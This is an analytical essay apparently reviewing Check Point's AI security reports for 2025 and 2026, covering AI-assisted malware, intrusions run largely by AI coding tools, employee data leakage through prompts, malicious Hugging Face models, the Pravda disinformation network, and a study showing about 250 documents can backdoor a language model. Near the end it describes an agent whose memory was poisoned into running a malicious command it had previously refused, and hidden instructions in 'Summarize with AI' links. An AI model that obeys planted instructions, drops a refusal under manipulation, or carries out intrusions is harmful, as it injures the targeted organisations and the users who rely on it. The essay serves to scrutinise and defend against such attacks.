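In April 2025, Check Point Research wrote that AI-developed malware was in its early stages, and FunkSec was a fair example. VoidLink, a framework the company revealed in January 2026, was far more capable, with more than 30 plug-ins for use after a break-in. Its developer gave the AI coding tool detailed specifications, and nothing in the finished code revealed the use of AI. Analysts who look only at finished malware will therefore undercount AI's role, and FunkSec's use of AI may have been easy to identify partly because its developers were careless. VoidLink is evidence of what one skilled person can now build, though Check Point's case study names no victims.

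Malware that queries an LLM while it runs is less mature. In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber security response team reported the first known example, LAMEHUG, which has links to Russia. A year later, Check Point Research judged that LAMEHUG and PromptLock, the first known ransomware of this type, were closer to proofs of concept than to widely used tools. This assessment is more cautious than Google's, which described a new phase.

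The second edition's central claim is that, during attacks, "AI has crossed from assistant to operator". Check Point Research wrote this in its July 2026 summary and said the change had spread from states to ordinary criminals. The strongest criminal case is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. One person, apparently seeking money, gained access to roughly 400 million records, including tax, patient and electoral data. Records on the attacker's servers show that the person typed 1,088 instructions and that AI tools carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

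These numbers support the claim that AI did most of the hands-on work, but not the introduction's description of intrusions with "minimal human direction". The attacker gave about 32 instructions per session, or one for every five commands, which suggests fairly close supervision. The introduction also refers to "criminal groups" breaching government agencies, while the Mexican case involved one person. In some ways a lone attacker is more worrying, because breaching nine agencies would once have been a large job for a team.

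Humans were less involved in the main example of a state-backed attack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese-linked group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Check Point pointed out that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would have let others verify this. In the Bissa Scanner campaign, by contrast, Check Point described AI as still an assistant. It helped the attackers improve their software and decide which stolen access was most valuable, but did not itself break in.

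Established ransomware groups have also begun to benefit. Lawfare describes the FortiBleed campaign, which has links to the INC and Lynx groups, as an AI-driven operation whose stolen logins have been used for extortion. Together these cases show that AI can run large parts of a real attack and that both criminals and states have used it this way, but not how often this happens. Most of the cases in the 2026 edition were discovered through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies rather than by the victims, so many more may be undiscovered. AI is probably still better described as an assistant for most people on the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied.

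Check Point's second edition describes the attack techniques as "mostly familiar" but says AI does in minutes what used to take a skilled attacker hours or days. Familiar defences still work, but defenders have less time to apply them. Attackers can now turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack within hours. The US cyber security agency CISA has ordered federal civilian agencies to fix certain highest-risk flaws within three days of disclosure, and its Indian counterpart, CERT-In, advises organisations to deal with the most critical ones within 12 hours.

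## Risks in companies' own use of AI

Employees can leak company data by typing it into an AI service, even when no attacker is involved. Check Point Research reported in 2025 that 1.25 per cent of prompts sent from company devices carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data, and another 7.5 per cent contained potentially sensitive information.

### What the 1 in 80 figure measures

The AI Security Report 2025 doesn't state how many prompts or companies GenAI Protect examined, or how GenAI Protect separates the two classes. Someone who pastes a customer list into a free chatbot takes a bigger risk than a colleague who sends it to a service bound by a confidentiality agreement, but both prompts might count as high-risk. GenAI Protect can also block a prompt before it leaves the company, but the report doesn't state how often it did.

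The lack of an error rate is a serious gap because high-risk prompts are rare. If the software caught every dangerous prompt but also wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless ones, it would flag 1.25 per cent of all prompts even if only about 0.25 per cent were dangerous. Four in five alerts would then be false alarms.

There is no count of actual harm either. A prompt sent to OpenAI or Microsoft has left the company, but outsiders see it only if something else goes wrong, such as a breach at the provider or the theft of an account. In the 2026 edition, Check Point Research reported that the consumer app Chat & Ask AI had exposed some 300 million messages from over 25 million people. It also reported that Check Point's own analysts had found a way to smuggle messages and files out of ChatGPT through the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI fixed that flaw in February 2026, and there was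 no sign that anyone had exploited it. These cases show how a sensitive prompt could reach an outsider, but nobody knows what share of the 1 in 80 sensitive prompts ever does.

The AI Security Report 2025 found AI services in at least 51 per cent of company networks each month. The category is broad and includes the writing assistant Grammarly (25 per cent) and the video tool Vidyard (21 per cent) as well as ChatGPT (37 per cent) and Microsoft's Copilot (27 per cent). National figures ranged from 68 per cent in Turkey to 24 per cent in Ukraine. No English-speaking country came near the top, and the report suggests that such countries depend less on translation tools. That doesn't explain why Switzerland, which has four national languages, was in the bottom five at 39 per cent.

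Check Point Research states these findings more strongly on its download page for the report. It says that 1 in 80 prompts "expose sensitive data to attackers", although the company receiving the prompt is an AI provider. It also drops the word "potentially" from the 7.5 per cent figure. The page also says that 12 per cent of employees use DeepSeek, but 12 per cent is the share of company networks on which the service appeared. A network counts even if it has only one user, so the two shares could be very different. If every company had 1,000 employees and each network with DeepSeek had one user, 0.012 per cent of employees would use it.

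In a smaller change, Check Point Research left the word "additional" out of the web summary, so readers could easily take the 1.25 per cent to be part of the 7.5 per cent.

### The rise to 4 per cent

Check Point's monthly figures help fill the gap between the two editions. The share of high-risk GenAI prompts was 1 in 54 in September 2025, according to Check Point's *Global Cyber Threats September 2025* (2025). It rose to 1 in 44 in October, according to BetaNews' *One in 44 GenAI prompts risks a data leak*, and to 1 in 35 in November, according to IT Voice (2025).

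| Period | High-risk prompts | Additional prompts with potentially sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 1.25% (1 in 80) | 7.5% |
| September 2025 | 1.9% (1 in 54) | 15% |
| October 2025 | 2.3% (1 in 44) | 19% |
| November 2025 | 2.9% (1 in 35) | 22% |
| January–May 2026, average | 3.45% (1 in 29) | not given |
| May 2026 | 4% (1 in 25) | not given |

In the 2026 edition, Check Point Research wrote that the high-risk share had doubled from 2 to 4 per cent "in a year", but the data cover only eight months, from October 2025 to May 2026. Part of the doubling comes from rounding, because the October figure was closer to 2.3 per cent. Check Point Research had already reported in the company's yearly survey in January that risky prompts increased by 97 per cent in 2025, but didn't specify whether their number or their share had increased.

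Employees may actually be sharing more data with AI tools. The average user sent 56 prompts in December 2025 and 70 in May 2026, and people who rely on AI for their work have to give it work documents. Check Point favours this explanation, particularly for business services, the industry with the highest rate.

A change in customers could have the same effect, because the rates differ between industries. Between January and May 2026 the high-risk share was 5.91 per cent in business services and 0.65 per cent in information technology. If Check Point had customers in just those two industries, and business services went from 30 to 65 per cent of all prompts, the average would rise from 2.2 to 4.1 per cent without anyone behaving differently. A shift between industries can't be the whole explanation, since the rate within business services also rose, from 5.50 per cent in January to 6.98 per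 cent in May, though Check Point may have gained new customers within that industry too.

The third possibility is that the classifier changed. In 2025 Check Point defined a high-risk prompt as one with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, while the 2026 edition defines it as one that includes sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data. Check Point doesn't say whether the software changed along with the wording. Both the high-risk class and the one below it grew quickly, and by November they made up about a quarter of all prompts. Moving the boundary between them would not explain this, because the lower class would have shrunk as the upper one grew. A classifier that had become more sensitive overall would fit the pattern.

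The share of high-risk prompts rose by more than half between September and November 2025. Office habits rarely change that fast, which is the best reason to suspect that the measurement, the mix of customers or both had changed. Check Point could test this by running its current classifier on old prompts or by following the same group of customers throughout. The 2026 edition reports neither test, so the figures are weak evidence that employees have become less careful.

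The difference in volume would matter to a company, though. If 1,000 users each send 70 prompts a month, they produce 875 high-risk prompts at the 2025 rate and 2,800 at the rate for May 2026. Staff would have to review about 40 alerts by hand every working day in the first case and nearly 130 in the second.

The 2026 edition also reports that between 87 and 93 per cent of organisations had at least one high-risk prompt each month. This is less alarming than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how many prompts companies send. If 4 per cent of prompts are high-risk and each prompt is independent of the others, 60 prompts give a 91 per cent chance of at least one high-risk prompt, and the average user alone sends more than 60 a month. The statistic also didn't follow the rise in the table, falling from 91 per cent in September to 87 per cent in October and November. The monthly bulletins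 limited it to organisations that use generative AI regularly, but the 2026 edition omits this condition.

Other measurements are hard to compare with Check Point's because they count different things. One study cited in the 2026 edition found that roughly one in five organisations had company data exposed through employees' personal AI accounts. Check Point counted prompts rather than organisations, and its figure may include leaks through approved tools, which the study excluded.

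In a more informative measurement, Check Point's own researchers scanned about 46,500 published code packages for a settings file in which the coding tool Claude Code saves commands the developer has approved. Developers had accidentally published the file in 428 packages, and about 1 in 13 of those files, or roughly 33, contained working login details. That number is small, but each case was a confirmed exposure of login details that anyone could have used.

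### The models on Hugging Face

Companies that use AI also depend on models built by others and on the material those models have learned from or looked up. Check Point Research's AI Security Report 2025 gives two examples of successful attacks on this supply chain. In the first, attackers supposedly uploaded 100 compromised models to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The report describes this as a prominent case of data poisoning.

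The original research, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, describes a different attack. Analysts at the software security company JFrog examined how a model could run code on the computer of the person who downloads it. Many models came in a file format called Pickle, which can contain program instructions as well as data. If an attacker hides instructions in such a file, they run when the victim loads the model. About a fifth of the models that JFrog flagged opened a connection that could let an attacker control the computer remotely, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. The attacker needs no access to the training data, and the model's answers may be normal.

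*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports that most of the roughly 100 uploads appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog described 10 as "truly malicious". Check Point therefore overstated the number of proven attacks about tenfold and miscategorized them, although its comparison with older attacks on the software supply chain was apt.

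The category matters because the defences are different. JFrog later added a scanner to Hugging Face that looks for malicious code in model files, but it is unlikely to catch a model that has only been trained to give false answers. Researchers at Mithril Security demonstrated that danger by uploading an altered language model, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face, according to Analytics India Magazine.

Malicious files on the site have since become a more serious problem. In 2026, a model disguised as an OpenAI privacy filter had 244,000 downloads before researchers discovered that it installed malware. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* calls this "artifact poisoning" to distinguish it from the corruption of training data. In the second edition of its report, Check Point likewise discussed the case under the software supply chain rather than poisoning.

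### Pravda and the 33 per cent figure

Check Point's other example is the Pravda network. The 33 per cent figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to 10 chatbots in three ways. In the "innocent" version, it asked neutrally whether the claim was true. In the "leading" version, it asked for details as if the claim were true. In the "malign" version, it tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, in some cases by including instructions for getting around the chatbot's safety rules.

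This produced 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 per cent of them, refuted it in 48.22 per cent and gave no useful response in 18.22 per cent. The 33 per cent therefore applies only to answers to questions about false claims that Pravda had promoted, not to everything chatbots say about Russia and Ukraine. A third of those questions were deliberate attempts to obtain misinformation. On its download page, Check Point shortened the finding to the claim that AI echoed Russian disinformation "in one-third of cases".

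The audit doesn't establish that Pravda caused the errors. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's articles, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a falsehood therefore had no link to Pravda. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network may have influenced more answers than those that linked to it. But Pravda mainly republishes material from Russian state media and other propagandists, and a chatbot could have found the same stories there. In an earlier NewsGuard test, in July 2024, chatbots repeated claims from a different set of fake news sites 32 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the claims were different, but it provides no evidence that Pravda had made chatbots less reliable.

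The figure of 3.6 million articles a year is also an estimate. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, calculated it from a rate of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and thought the real number was probably higher. NewsGuard wrote that this mass of propaganda was now part of the output of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its audit cited only 92 different articles from the network.

Check Point's evidence of intent is also indirect. It quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard doesn't describe Dougan as running Pravda, and cites a French government agency that traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The better evidence is that the sites have almost no human readers. One of the English-language sites gets about 955 visitors a month.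 Since the network publishes thousands of articles a day for so few people, the articles are probably meant for search engines or AI systems.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that deliberate manipulation explains what chatbots say. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country, and got 416 answers. Five per cent of the answers supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, but only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

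All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were responses to narrow questions, taken either from NewsGuard or from obscure Pravda stories. None were responses to the three questions about well-known false claims that reputable media had already debunked. The researchers attributed the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot searching the web finds mostly unreliable ones. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions.

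The study is small. Thirteen questions can't represent a whole propaganda campaign, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answers each time, so the 416 answers contain much less information than 416 independent answers would. The low rate of 5 per cent also depends on the choice of questions, as does NewsGuard's higher rate.

A more basic difficulty is that data voids and manipulation can work together. A propagandist who wants chatbots to repeat a story has the best chance with a subject that nobody else has covered. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) says that hostile states may be targeting data voids for this reason, and Ridl argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their results are good evidence that Pravda has not corrupted chatbots' answers in general, but much weaker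 evidence against retrieval poisoning, which only requires a false article to turn up in the chatbot's search.

NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the threat. Four days after publishing the audit, NewsGuard (2025) launched a service to protect AI companies' models from foreign influence operations. Check Point repeated the 33 per cent figure in its 2026 edition without mentioning the dispute.

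### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

The 2026 edition adds a study that Anthropic published in late 2025, which found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the model's size. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the model receives a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the number of documents needed is fixed, larger models are not harder to poison just because they are trained on more text. Many people had assumed they would be, because they thought an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data.

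The 250-document study doesn't fully support Check Point Research's conclusion that large-scale poisoning no longer requires the resources of a Pravda network. An attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger, so the 250 documents may be the only ones in the training data that contain it. A false story about Ukraine would have to outweigh everything else about Ukraine in the training data, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could do that. The experiments covered models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, according to servtep's *AI PROMPT 002 LLM Poisoning*. Today's leading models are far larger. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the training data.

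A medical study described by Vectra AI tested an attack closer to what propagandists want. Replacing 0.001 per cent of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. This amount is a share of the training data, so an attacker needs more documents as the data grows. In a collection of one trillion tokens (the fragments into which models divide text), that share would be 10 million tokens, or 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. Pravda publishes about that many articles in a day. It might therefore publish enough text to affect training, though developers who remove duplicates and unreliable sites would discard much of it.

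Companies are more likely to encounter poisoning on a smaller scale, in the AI assistants their employees already use. Check Point's researchers sent an AI agent ordinary chat messages that gradually filled its long-term memory with false notes about whom to trust. The agent then ran a malicious command it had previously refused. Microsoft found 50 cases of a milder version from 31 companies, which had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. One click added a lasting note to the user's AI assistant to treat the company as a trusted source. An employee who later asked that assistant to compare suppliers could get a biased recommendation without knowing why.
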